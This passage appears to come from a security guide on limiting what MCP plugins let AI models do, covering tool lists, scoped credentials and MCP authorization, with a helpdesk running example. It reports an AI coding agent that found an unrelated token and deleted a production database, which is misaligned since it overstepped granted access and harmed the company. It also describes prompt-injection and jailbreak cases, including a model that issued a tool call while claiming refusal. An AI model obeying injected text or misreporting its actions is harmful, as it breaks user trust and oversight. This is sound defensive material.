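Anyone who can connect to the plugin server can write tool calls without involving a model. That was enough to exploit the Pinot server and the hidden Kubernetes tools. A user of the chat application can instead ask the model, as AppSec Labs' tester did. No part of the system checked whether he was entitled to what he requested. Some writers call this direct prompt injection, although the account does not show him hiding anything or tricking the model into ignoring a rule.

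An attacker needs injected text when they can't reach the plugin server or the chat and can only send something the model will later read. Examples include a helpdesk customer who writes a ticket and someone attacking a plugin that runs only on another person's computer. Willison points out that the danger arises whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, and isn't specific to MCP. In his example, a WhatsApp message contains instructions to forward the recipient's other messages to a stranger's number.

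Injected text becomes much more harmful when combined with one of the four flaws. In a well-built helpdesk plugin, an attacker who submits a malicious ticket could misuse only the eight operations the plugin presents. If the plugin had the FastMCP flaw, the attacker could use the ticket to instruct the model to pass a specially written value as a ticket number, and would then reach operations that neither the model nor the employee knew about.

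The distinction also affects which defenses help. A confirmation prompt can stop an injected call if the employee notices that the request is strange. It doesn't help when the employee is the attacker and approves their own request, or when a script calls the server directly and no prompt appears. Filters that look for suspicious instructions in tickets have the same limits.

### Why instructions to the model are not access control

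A developer can't rely on an instruction such as "Never use administrative operations" to restrict a model that can reach too much. Ananto and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, two harmless stand-in tools with dangerous names and telling it to decline dangerous requests. When a user asked it to repeat text that had the form of a tool call, the model refused and no tool ran. The user then described the request as hypothetical and asked again, and the model produced a real tool call with the user's arguments.

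LangGraph, the framework that connected the model to the tools, ran the call immediately. The model wrote that it couldn't help with the request only after the tool had returned its result. Someone who read only the chat would have seen two refusals and could have concluded that the instruction had worked. The researchers reproduced the underlying behavior in six frameworks and reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers.

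Llama 3.1 8B is old and small, and a current model would probably be harder to fool. But the instruction would still be only one piece of text in the model's input, and the attacker may have written some of the rest. An access check in the server's code uses the caller's identity and the requested operation, so the wording of a request doesn't affect the result.

Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 forbidden requests. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. A script can easily make 1,000 attempts, and if the forbidden operation issues new API keys, the attacker needs only one success.

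Instructions also don't affect calls that the model doesn't make, such as Krut's test request or a direct call to a hidden Kubernetes tool.

Instructions still reduce accidents, and they can express rules that are hard to write in code, such as not closing a ticket while the customer sounds unhappy. At worst, breaking that rule means someone has to reopen a ticket. But a rule against reading personnel complaints is easy to enforce in code, and breaking it even once reveals something the company can't make secret again.

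A developer can find out which kind of protection a plugin has by deleting the instruction in a test copy and sending the forbidden request again. If the request now succeeds, only the instruction was blocking it.

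## Choosing which operations to offer the model

Leaving a tool out of a well-built plugin enforces a limit on what the model can do through it, which an instruction to the model does not. How strict that limit is depends on how the developer builds the tool list.

### Four designs compared

A developer can write a few tools by hand, generate one tool for every operation in an OpenAPI document, or generate the tools and filter some out. The developer can also offer a few generic tools that search the API and call any part of it. This is how the four designs would look at the helpdesk company, whose plugin key works for all 120 operations:

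| Design | Tools | Operations presented | Operations reachable | Tokens for definitions | Work when the API grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 8 | 8 | 120 | 1,600 to 6,000 | Write a tool if users need one |
| Generated | 104 | 104 | 120 | 21,000 to 77,000 | Run the generator again |
| Generated and filtered | About 85 | About 85 | 120 | 17,000 to 63,000 | Run the generator again and check what the filter kept |
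| Generic | 2 | 120 | 120 | About 1,000 | None |

The generator reads the public OpenAPI document, so it misses the 16 debug and internal operations. The filtered row assumes that the filter described below removes 18.4% of the tools, as it did in tests. The token counts for the first three designs use the earlier range of 200 to 740 tokens per tool, and the count for the last design comes from a real server.

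The generic design has the shortest tool list but the widest reach, because a model can call all 120 operations through its two generic tools even if the plugin has no flaws. Its calculated excess is zero, as it was for free-form query tools. An auditor who compared plugins only by excess or tool list length would therefore rate this design the safest, although it is the riskiest.

Hand-picking takes the most work, but logs of what people use can guide the choice. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, summarizes a talk in which GitHub's Morrow explained how the company chose the default tools for its MCP server. Concentrating on common workflows cut the server's initial context use by about 49%. Further merging left about 40 default tools. GitHub found that users who load only 3 to 10 of the most used tools can use 60% to 90% less context than with the default groups.

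Usage logs show what people need but not what could go wrong, so a developer should check each popular operation against the audit's ranking of harm before offering it.

### Generic tools that reach a whole API

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, has an API with more than 2,500 endpoints. It used to publish a separate MCP server for each product, but Carey explains in *Code Mode* that hand-maintained servers could not keep up with the API. In 2026, the company released one server for all its products, with two tools called `search` and `execute`. Each tool takes one argument, JavaScript that the model writes.

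Carey's example starts with a user who asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of malicious traffic:

1. The model writes code for `search` that looks through Cloudflare's OpenAPI document for operations on firewall rules. The code runs on Cloudflare's server and returns ten matching operations, so the model never has to read the whole document.
2. The model uses `search` again to look up the details of one operation.
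3. The model writes code for `execute` that lists the website's existing rules.
4. The model writes a longer piece of code that fetches two sets of rules in a single call.

Cloudflare compares the context cost of this design with that of ordinary tools:

| Design | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint, with full definitions | 2,594 | About 1,170,000 |
| One tool per endpoint, with required parameters only | 2,594 | About 244,000 |
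| Code Mode | 2 | About 1,000 |

Carey's 99.9% saving is relative to a list too long for most models to load. Compared with the helpdesk's eight hand-written tools, two generic tools would save 600 to 5,000 tokens. The 1,000-token figure also excludes the search results and the code, which take up context during the task. Carey doesn't report how often the model's code does what the user wanted.

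Cloudflare runs the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no file system or environment variables (settings where developers often keep keys). The sandbox blocks requests to outside addresses by default. According to Cloudflare, the code can call a function that sends API requests, but the credential stays outside the sandbox. When users connect, they choose which permissions to grant, and the server limits its token to those.

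Some Cloudflare endpoints return an empty list when the token lacks a scope, and a model could mistake that for an empty account. The server turns these replies into errors that name the missing scope. Auditors should watch for empty lists in other APIs, because even with a successful status code, one may not mean that the key has access.

The sandbox protects Cloudflare's server and the credential, but only the token restricts which Cloudflare operations the code can call. If a user grants permission to edit firewall rules for one task and the connection stays open, injected text in a later task could make the model use that permission. A plugin with hand-picked tools and the same token would at least limit the model to those tools.

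Generic tools also weaken checks that rely on tool names. The name `execute` doesn't show whether a call reads a setting or deletes a website's configuration. A careful host would have to ask for confirmation every time, and the user would have to read JavaScript to answer sensibly. The `Mcp-Name` header, which helps auditors match requests to tools, would show the same name for every action.

This design suits administrators who manage their own accounts, need many parts of a large API and can choose a token with narrow permissions. Cloudflare recommends it for large APIs whose full definitions should stay out of the model's context. The helpdesk's employees need only eight operations, so they would gain little from it. If the company still wanted this design, the function that sends requests for the model's code could check each method and path against a list of allowed operations.

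### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An allow-list permits the model to use only the operations it names, while a deny-list permits all operations except those it names. The two can produce identical tool lists at first, but when developers later add an operation to the API, only the deny-list permits it by default.

Suppose the helpdesk company adds `POST /tickets/export`, which emails a file of tickets to any address. Hand-picked tools are an allow-list, so the model can't call the new operation until someone writes a tool for it. A generator adds a tool the next time it runs, provided the operation is in the OpenAPI document. A filter that removes risky categories is a deny-list, so it lets the new tool through unless the export falls into one of those categories. With generic tools, the model can use the operation as soon as the backend supports it. Carey presents this as an advantage, since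 new Cloudflare products need no new tool definitions. For the helpdesk, it would mean that the model could send out customer data without anyone having decided to allow it.

People are also likely to notice mistakes sooner in an allow-list than in a deny-list. If an allow-list leaves out a useful operation, an employee will probably complain that the assistant can't do something, but nobody may notice that a deny-list leaves out a dangerous operation until someone uses it. Similarly, a misspelled name on an allow-list makes a tool unavailable, while on a deny-list it may leave the tool available.

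GitHub's MCP server supports both kinds of list. Users can allow individual tools or whole groups and exclude tools by name. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, exclusions override everything else. One of its examples turns on the group for pull requests (proposed code changes) but excludes the tools for creating and merging them. The guide describes the result as read and review tools only. That would stop being true if GitHub expanded the group with another tool that changes pull requests.

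An allow-list of tool groups can become less strict if the vendor changes what the groups contain. The same problem can occur within a single merged tool. If the tool has a `method` parameter and the vendor adds a new method, the tool can do more even though its name on the allow-list is unchanged. A developer who relies on an allow-list should record the permitted values of such parameters along with the tool names, and check both for changes after each update.

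### How AutoMCP's filter decides what to drop

AutoMCP is the generator that Mastouri and colleagues built for their study. Its filter drops the kinds of operation that vendors most often leave out, in four steps:

1. It labels each operation. Some labels come from the operation's form, such as "read-only", "destructive" or "deprecated". Others describe its subject, such as user management, and GPT-4.1 assigns these from the tags in the OpenAPI document.
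2. It takes each category's omission rate, the share of the category's operations that have no tool in the 42 vendor servers studied. The rate comes in two versions. One averages the rates of the individual APIs, and the other pools all their operations.
3. It drops a category if either version is above the 75th percentile, the value that about three-quarters of the categories don't exceed.
4. It removes an operation only if all the operation's labels belong to dropped categories.

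The fourth step protects operations that serve several purposes. For example, an operation labeled both "user management" and "analytics" stays because vendors often present the analytics category.

The filter drops six categories. Two, deprecated and destructive operations, concern form. The other four concern subject, and key management narrowly misses joining them:

| Subject | Average omission rate across APIs | Pooled omission rate | Dropped? |
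|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 95.5% | 94.3% | Yes |
| Authentication | 94.4% | 94.5% | Yes |
| Settings | 90.4% | 97.4% | Yes |
| User management | 88.8% | 95.9% | Yes |
| Key management | 86.9% | 87.5% | No |
| Organizations | 84.2% | 93.1% | No |
| *Threshold for subjects* | *89.2%* | *94.3%* | |

Vendors leave out about 87% of key management operations, which cover encryption keys, signing keys and API keys. The filter still keeps the category because that rate is 2.3 percentage points below the threshold.

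That result depends on how the threshold is calculated. The six dropped categories match the published rates if the threshold is calculated separately for form and subject, as in the paper's tables. However, the paper describes one threshold across all categories. With the usual percentile calculation, that threshold would equal key management's average rate, and the published formula would then drop key management too. The choice of percentile method shouldn't determine whether a model gets a tool for issuing API keys.

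A percentile also measures how unusual a category is rather than how dangerous it is. If vendors omitted nearly every risky category at the same high rate, the filter would drop only those with slightly higher rates.

#### Testing the filter on the helpdesk

Suppose the helpdesk company ran AutoMCP on a complete OpenAPI document of its 120 operations, including the debug and internal ones, and on a new operation that deletes tickets in bulk. The results would depend on the tags, but they might look like this:

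| Operation | Likely subject labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `PUT /users/{id}/role` | User management, authorization | Removed |
| `POST /keys` | Authentication, key management | Kept |
| `GET /debug/config` | Settings if it has a "configuration" tag, otherwise "other" | Removed or kept |
| `GET /internal/changed-tickets` | Other | Kept |
| `POST /tickets/bulk-delete` | Other | Kept |
| `DELETE /tickets/{id}` | Other | Unclear |

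The filter would keep `POST /keys`, which the audit ranked as the most harmful operation. The tag "API keys" is typical of both the authentication and key management categories, and an operation stays if any of its categories is kept. The bulk deletion passes because AutoMCP defines "destructive" as any operation that uses the HTTP method DELETE, while many APIs use POST for deletions, especially bulk ones.

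The rule is ambiguous for `DELETE /tickets/{id}`. The operation counts as destructive but also has the label "other", which the filter doesn't drop, so a literal reading of the fourth step would keep it. That reading would also keep every GET operation, because "read-only" isn't a dropped category either. Yet the filter removed 1,636 operations, probably more than a literal reading would remove, so AutoMCP presumably ignores some labels. A developer who uses it should inspect the resulting tool list instead of relying on the description.

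Labeling errors add to the uncertainty. Checked against human labels, GPT-4.1 found 86% of the correct subject labels, and 92% of the labels it assigned were correct. If it misses the only subject label on a sensitive operation, that operation may be labeled "other" and remain available to the model.

#### The effect on tool counts

Mastouri and colleagues ran the filter on the documents of 77 APIs. They then merged pairs of operations such as `GET /tickets` and `GET /tickets/{id}` into one tool with an optional ticket number:

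| Stage | Tools across 77 APIs | Median tools per API |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 8,890 | 73 |
| After filtering | 7,254 | 60 |
| After filtering and merging | 6,768 | 49 |

The two steps together cut the total number of tools by 23.9%. Merging accounted for 486 of the 2,122 tools removed but took away no abilities. The researchers tested 232 of the merged endpoints, and all behaved as before.

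The filter removed few operations from most APIs, with a median of five and an average of 21. GitHub's API lost the most tools, 325, but still had 789. The overall median of 49 tools is at the top of the range of 30 to 50 beyond which Anthropic reports that models choose tools less well.

AutoMCP's filter is a reasonable way to draft the list of tools. If a developer then reviews the remaining tools and writes down the ones to keep, the result is an allow-list, and new operations have to go through the same review.

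### Writing a narrow tool

Even a hand-picked list can reach the whole API if one of its tools is too broad. This one would undo all the selection in the helpdesk plugin:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def helpdesk_request(method: str, path: str, body: dict | None = None):
    """Send any request to the helpdesk API."""
    return api.request(method, path, json=body)
```

It is tempting to write because it replaces eight functions with one and never needs updating. Narrow versions of three of the helpdesk's tools take a little more code:

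```python
from typing import Annotated, Literal
from pydantic import Field

TicketId = Annotated[int, Field(ge=1)]
NoteText = Annotated[str, Field(max_length=2000)]

@mcp.tool()
def get_ticket(ticket_id: TicketId) -> dict:
    """Fetch the subject, status and text of one ticket."""
    ticket = api.get(f"/tickets/{ticket_id}")
    return {name: ticket[name] for name in ("id", "subject", "status", "text")}

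@mcp.tool()
def set_ticket_status(ticket_id: TicketId,
                      status: Literal["open", "pending", "solved"]) -> dict:
    """Change the status of one ticket."""
    ticket = api.patch(f"/tickets/{ticket_id}", json={"status": status})
    return {"id": ticket["id"], "status": ticket["status"]}

@mcp.tool()
def add_internal_note(ticket_id: TicketId, text: NoteText) -> dict:
    """Add a note that only employees can see."""
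    api.post(f"/tickets/{ticket_id}/comments",
             json={"text": text, "public": False})
    return {"added": True}
```

The code fixes each tool's request method and path, and the model supplies only a ticket number.

The `TicketId` type accepts only positive whole numbers, which prevents the path flaw found in FastMCP. If a service's identifiers contain letters, a pattern that allows only letters, digits and hyphens also prevents the flaw.

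The model chooses a ticket's status from a list that contains only open, pending and solved. If the backend also has a status such as "purged" that deletes the ticket a day later, the model can't set it through the tool.

**The tool builds the request body itself.** If `set_ticket_status` passed the backend a dictionary of fields supplied by the model, the model could change anything the backend lets that request change, such as the ticket's owner. This could happen even though the path was correct and the tool's name suggested a harmless action.

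**The tool returns only the fields the task needs.** The backend's reply might include the customer's phone number, internal ratings and a link for downloading attachments. `get_ticket` selects four fields and discards the rest. If the backend later adds a field, the tool won't pass it to the model. Shorter replies also use less context.

Some tools need free text, such as an employee's search for "printer on third floor", but the text can be a single value in an otherwise fixed request. The search tool should pass the text to the HTTP library as a query parameter, so that the library encodes it, and limit the number of results. A limit of 20 tickets per call stops a single request from copying the whole database, although it doesn't stop an attacker from sending many requests.

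The note tool also limits what a combination of tools can do. Errico and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Someone who controls the untrusted content can then try to make the model leak the private data. They suggest choosing tools selectively to make this combination less likely. The original helpdesk plugin has all three with only eight tools. It reads customer profiles, reads tickets that anyone can write, and can add comments that customers see. Restricting comments to internal notes removes the most obvious way to send data out while still letting employees record what they learned.

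With this restriction, employees can no longer ask the assistant to reply to a customer. If they need that, the assistant could save a draft for the employee to send. Recording requests that the assistant can't fulfill would also help developers decide which tools to consider next.

Even with narrow parameters, `get_ticket` would return ticket 977, the personnel complaint, to anyone who asked unless the server checked the employee's permissions.

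### Tool groups and read-only mode in GitHub's server

GitHub's MCP server is a useful example of tool selection because one vendor maintains it, its code is public and users can configure it in several ways. The documentation for version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) released in June, lists 20 groups of tools, called toolsets, for areas such as repositories, issues (reports of bugs and tasks), security alerts and notifications. The server enables five by default: context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users. Another GitHub page lists only three defaults, leaving out context and users, so it is a good idea to record the tools the server actually offers.

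Users of GitHub's server can add groups of tools, individual tools or both. If they request a tool that doesn't exist, the server stops at startup with an error, so they learn about typing mistakes immediately. The documentation lists each tool's parameters and the token scope it needs, which makes the server much easier to audit than most.

The local version of the server has a "dynamic" mode, according to the configuration guide. It starts with three tools that let the model list the available groups, look inside them and turn them on. This saves context, but it lets the model change its own tool list. A company that chose its groups for security reasons should leave the mode off.

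Read-only mode removes every tool that can change something, even tools the user has requested by name. Morrow explained that GitHub had to build it because chat applications generally didn't let users filter tools by MCP's standard read-only label.

*Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test of this feature by a developer at the Japanese company Classmethod. The developer started the server in read-only mode and called `create_repository`, which was missing from the tool list. The server returned an unknown-tool error. The Kubernetes server described earlier failed this test because it hid tools without blocking them. The developer tested one tool in one version, but the source code applies the same rule to all tools.

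The rule depends on a label that GitHub's developers set on each tool. A tool without the label is treated as able to write, so forgetting the label removes the tool from read-only mode, which is safer than leaving it available. But a tool that changes data and has the read-only label by mistake would stay available.

Read-only mode does not change the user's token. GitHub's documentation lists the `repo` scope as required for both `actions_get`, which reads the results of automated workflows, and `actions_run_trigger`, which starts them. A classic token used to read workflow results can therefore also start workflows. Read-only mode removes `actions_run_trigger` from the list, but a person or agent that finds the token can still start workflows by calling GitHub's API directly.

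Even if the developer cut the list to a single read-only tool, the helpdesk's key would still work for all 120 operations. Classmethod's developer recommends combining read-only mode with a fine-grained token that has limited permissions.

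## Limiting what the plugin's credential can do

The plugin's credential needs its own limits, because a developer can easily issue one with far more authority than the job requires. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, discovered this in April 2026.

### A token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS ran its service on Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single API call, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

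heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a service's data storage. It needed a token for that and found one in an unrelated part of the company's files. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domain names, but it worked for Railway's entire API, including the operation that deletes volumes.

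Crane says that Railway's token-creation process gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees that the token had account-wide access, the most that Railway offers, and that the process didn't make it obvious which level to choose.

Railway's other credentials are narrower. A workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one project or in one environment of that project. Railway's OAuth, designed for third-party apps, lets a user grant more specific permissions. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is only partly true, because workspace and project tokens, as he describes them, limit where a token works but not what it can do there. If the custom domains belonged to production services, a token for managing them had to work in production, and it could probably also have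 deleted the production volume. A project token would at least have protected everything outside that project.

PocketOS got its data back. heise's article describes the company working from a three-month-old backup, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered everything from the database. Crane confirmed this, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

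According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volume deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. That protects against this particular accident, but not against someone using an account-wide token to copy the data.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong. The agent at PocketOS didn't need a tool for deleting volumes, because it could read files and send its own HTTP requests. An agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if somebody had left an old token on the disk.

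### Whose rights the credential carries

The helpdesk plugin's shared account key costs almost nothing to run. But if someone steals it, the company has to revoke it, which also stops any other program that uses it.

A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. The company could create one for the plugin and give it a role that permits only the eight operations the plugin presents. If someone stole the account's credential, the company could cancel the account without disturbing anything else. But the backend would receive every request from that same account, whichever employee made it, so someone in sales could still read ticket 977, the personnel complaint.

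With a delegated token, each employee signs in and allows the plugin to act for them. The backend carries out a request only if both the employee's rights and the token's scopes permit it. It would refuse the salesman's request for ticket 977 without any new code in the plugin, if it already enforces each employee's rights when they use the ticket system directly.

Delegated tokens have weaknesses too. If an administrator connects the plugin and grants it broad scopes, its token is nearly as dangerous as the account key. Attackers can also trick people into approving a malicious app. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on the security of credentials used by programs, cites research on 2025 campaigns of this kind that affected 900 organizations' tenants and 3,000 user accounts. A remote plugin server that stores its users' tokens may hold one for every employee, so a break-in could expose them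 all.

The company can narrow a delegated token further by exchanging it for a new one for each task. When an employee asks about ticket 4812, the plugin server sends the employee's token to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and gets back one that can only read tickets and expires after a few minutes. OAuth's token exchange standard covers this process. Fixed rules, such as one set of permissions for each tool, should determine what access each task gets, because if the model chooses, injected text can make it request more than the task needs.

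| Credential | Whose rights it carries | What a thief gains | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account key | The whole account's | All 120 operations on all records, until someone cancels the key | Almost nothing |
| Service account | Those of a role made for the plugin | The role's operations on all records, until someone cancels the credential | Defining the role, replacing the credential regularly |
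| Delegated token | The employee's, limited by scopes | What one employee could do within those scopes, until the token expires | An authorization server, a sign-in for each employee, safe storage for many tokens |
| Token exchanged per task | The employee's, limited to the task | A few operations for a few minutes | All of the above, plus an exchange for each task and rules for what each task needs |

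Short lifetimes help most with credentials that people forget to delete. They do little to stop an attacker or agent who already has a valid token, since the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. But if the PocketOS token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it in an old file.

Credentials leak often enough that a company should plan for it. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files in 2025. The hosting company can lose credentials too. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 break-in at Railway, unrelated to PocketOS. The attacker obtained and decrypted customer variables, the settings where developers often keep keys, from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A customer with a perfectly written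 plugin could have lost its key that way, and the damage would have depended on what the key permitted.

For the helpdesk company, delegated tokens fit best because its employees already have accounts with the right permissions. A plugin that runs a nightly report has no employee to sign in, so a service account with a narrow role suits it better. Per-task exchange is worth the extra work mainly where a single misuse would do serious harm. A shared account key is hard to justify for anything beyond a test copy.

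### What scopes do to the helpdesk's excess

Suppose the helpdesk company replaces the account key with a token that has two scopes, `tickets:read` and `tickets:write`. In this API, `tickets:read` covers everything connected with handling a ticket, including customer profiles and help articles. Together, the two scopes permit 34 operations:

| Kind of operation | Permitted by the old key | Permitted by the two scopes | Presented | Excess with the scopes |
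|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 62 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Write | 30 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Administrative | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debug | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 34 | 8 | 26 |

The excess falls 77%, from 112 operations to 26. The credential can no longer reach the four operations that the audit ranked as most harmful, including those that create keys and change roles. It can still call `DELETE /tickets/{id}`, because deleting a ticket counts as writing.

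The figure of 26 depends on the backend checking scopes on every operation. The old key already permitted everything, so it made no difference whether some operations also accepted requests without a credential. But if the developers of the eight internal operations left out the login check, those eight stay reachable with the new token, and the excess is 34. The auditor should therefore repeat the test of all 120 operations with the new token and again without one.

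A company that owns the API can define a scope for exactly the eight operations the plugin presents, so that the credential allows nothing else. A developer who uses another company's API has to accept the scopes that company offers, even one as broad as GitHub's `repo`.

### The MCP authorization rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains MCP's current rules for issuing and checking tokens between the chat application and the plugin server, which date from the July 28, 2026 revision. Supporting authorization is optional. The rules apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges messages with the host directly should instead take its credentials from the environment. About half of the REST-backed servers that Mastouri and colleagues studied run only locally, so these rules do little for them.

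If the helpdesk plugin ran as a remote server that followed the specification, an employee's first connection would work like this:

1. The chat application sends a request without a token. The plugin server returns a 401 error with the address of a metadata document and, ideally, the scope that the request needs, such as `tickets:read`.
2. The application fetches the document, which lists the authorization server that issues tokens for the plugin.
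3. The application identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is to use the web address of a file that describes the application.
4. The application opens a browser page where the employee signs in and approves the scopes. Its request includes a `resource` parameter with the plugin server's address.
5. The authorization server sends back a code through the browser, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. Only the application that started the process has the secret needed for the exchange, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
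6. The application sends the token in a header with every request to the plugin server.

The Model Context Protocol forbids clients from putting the token in the URL's query string. URLs end up in logs and indexes. For example, WordPress published the URL that contained AI Engine users' token.

#### A token for one server only

The `resource` parameter in step 4 ties the token to a single plugin server. Without it, a malicious plugin could collect an employee's token and use it on another plugin that trusts the same authorization server. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to send the parameter since June 2025.

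The plugin server also has to check every token it receives and reject any that the authorization server issued for something else. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), clients must always send the `resource` parameter, but it binds tokens only when the authorization server supports it. If the authorization server ignores it, the plugin's developer needs another way to confirm that a token was meant for the plugin.

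The July 2026 revision adds a similar rule for the application's own credentials. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an application must store its credentials for each authorization server separately and never use them with another server.

#### No passing the token on

The plugin server must not forward the employee's token to the backend. If it calls another API, it needs a separate token from that API's authorization server.

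Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why the specification forbids forwarding the employee's token to the backend, even though doing so takes one line of code and would identify the employee. If the backend accepted the same token, the employee's application could call the backend directly and bypass the plugin's rate limits and input checks. The backend's log could also attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

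The rule bars the plugin server from using a particular token, but it doesn't limit what the separate credential can do. The helpdesk plugin could check each employee's token correctly and then call the backend with its old account key. It could still reach all 120 operations, and the backend still couldn't identify the employee making the request. The specification does require servers to keep data from reaching unauthorized people, so returning ticket 977 to a salesman would violate it, but the developer has to decide how to prevent that.

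A plugin server that signs in to another company's service on behalf of many applications can also let an attacker gain access without the user's approval. The plugin server often has one fixed identity with the other company's authorization server, which may remember a user's first approval in a browser cookie and skip the approval page the next time. An attacker can then register their own application with the plugin server and send the user a link. Because the browser still has the cookie, the user never sees the approval page, and the access goes to the attacker. To prevent this, the plugin server must keep its own record of which applications each user has approved, and ask the user about any new one before sending them to the authorization server.

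#### Small scopes first, more on request

The specification encourages a plugin to start with few permissions. When an employee with a read-only token asks the assistant to mark a ticket as solved, the plugin server refuses and names the missing scope. In simplified form, the reply looks like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="tickets:write"
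```

The application can then ask the employee to approve the extra scope, get a new token and try again. It should give up after a few attempts. Model Context Protocol added this step-by-step way of requesting scopes in November 2025.

The plugin's developer largely determines how small the first set of scopes is. If the 401 error in step 1 doesn't name a scope, the application requests every scope in the server's metadata document. The security guide justifies this default by explaining that a general-purpose chat application can't know which of a plugin's scopes matter, so the user should choose on the approval page. But the guide also lists publishing every possible scope in that document as a common mistake. A developer who makes this mistake will get broad tokens even from applications that follow the rules.

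Tokens also tend to accumulate scopes. When the application asks for a new scope, it should request the old ones too, so that the employee doesn't lose them. An employee who changes one ticket's status in the morning may therefore leave the plugin with write access for the rest of the day, including when it reads a malicious ticket in the afternoon. The specification gives no procedure for removing scopes once the task is over. A developer can compensate by making tokens with write access expire sooner, though employees will then see more approval pages.

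Asking for permission too often also causes problems. The security guide warns that people decline requests with too many scopes. Others will approve whatever appears, which is worse. As a compromise, the guide recommends requesting the scope an operation needs together with related scopes that people usually use with it. The helpdesk's two scopes seem few enough to request separately.

### Scopes for individual tools

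A plugin server can also use the scopes in the caller's token to decide which tools the caller may use. It needs to enforce this both when it lists tools and when it runs one. mcp-server-kubernetes restricted only the list, so callers could still run the hidden tools.

Okta, whose products manage employees' logins and permissions, does both in its MCP server. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes the feature, which is still in early access. After the user signs in, the server reads the scopes in the token and removes every tool whose required scope is missing. If someone without the scope tries the action anyway, the server returns an error in the tool's result.

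Okta's tools are broad, so much of the audit depends on the second check. The `okta_user_management` tool maps to two scopes, one for reading user accounts and one for managing them. The customization tool maps to eight, covering brands, templates, domains and email domains. The tool list doesn't show whether the token permits reading, managing or both. An auditor should record the scopes along with the tool names and test one operation that the token should refuse.

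The software company Progress lets the operator of its MCP server assign scopes to tools in a settings file. The server hides a tool from callers who lack its scopes and refuses their calls to it. A setting called `default` covers all tools that the file doesn't list by name. For a helpdesk plugin, the same format might look like this:

```json
{
  "security": {
    "authorization": {
      "tools": {
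        "default": ["helpdesk.unassigned"],
        "get_ticket": ["tickets:read"],
        "set_ticket_status": ["tickets:write"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Progress recommends always setting a default scope, and its example uses a general access scope that every ordinary caller would presumably have. That blocks outsiders, but any ordinary caller could use a new tool that nobody remembered to add to the settings file. The helpdesk version defaults to a scope that the company never gives to anyone, so the file works as an allow-list and a forgotten tool stays unavailable until someone assigns it a scope.

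Progress's documentation lists HTTP 401 as the error for a missing scope, while the MCP specification uses 403 for a valid token that lacks a permission and 401 for a missing or invalid token. An application that relies only on the status code might make the employee repeat the whole sign-in and end up with the same token.

Developers who write their own server can put the rule into the `allowed` function that the corrected Kubernetes example used for both listing and calling:

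```python
REQUIRED = {
    "get_ticket": {"tickets:read"},
    "set_ticket_status": {"tickets:write"},
    "add_internal_note": {"tickets:write"},
}

def allowed(caller, name):
    return name in REQUIRED and REQUIRED[name] <= caller.scopes
```

The `<=` operator checks that the caller has every scope in the set. A tool with no entry is unavailable. If the company later adds a broad scope that is meant to include narrower ones, this code will refuse callers who have only the broad scope unless it replaces that scope with its parts before comparing.

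Tool scopes limit what the employee's application can ask of the plugin server, but they don't limit the credential the plugin server uses with the backend, so both credentials need limits. Suppose an employee's token has only `tickets:read`, but the plugin still calls the backend with the account key. If `get_ticket` had FastMCP's path flaw, the employee could use it to read the debug configuration, because the scope check would allow the call to `get_ticket` and the backend would accept the account key.

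### What scopes can't decide

P0 Security, which sells access control products, argues that scopes are useful but inadequate for MCP. NHI Mgmt Group summarizes and endorses its argument. Neither gives data on how often scopes fail, so the argument depends on its reasoning, most of which the helpdesk example supports.

Scopes are coarse. For example, `tickets:write` covers deleting a ticket as well as adding a note. Giving each operation its own scope would fix this, but the helpdesk would then have 120 scopes. NHI Mgmt Group calls this "scope sprawl" and expects it to produce duplicate rules and a list that nobody maintains. This is more of a problem for a company with dozens of plugins than for the developer of one plugin with eight tools, who could manage eight scopes or a single scope covering all eight tools.

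Scopes are also fixed when the authorization server issues the token. If an employee moves from the personnel department to sales at noon, a token issued at nine that morning still has its old scopes. A short token lifetime reduces the delay before the change takes effect but doesn't remove it. The backend can avoid the delay by looking up the employee's current permissions for each request and using the token only to establish who the employee is and which kinds of operation they have allowed the plugin to perform.

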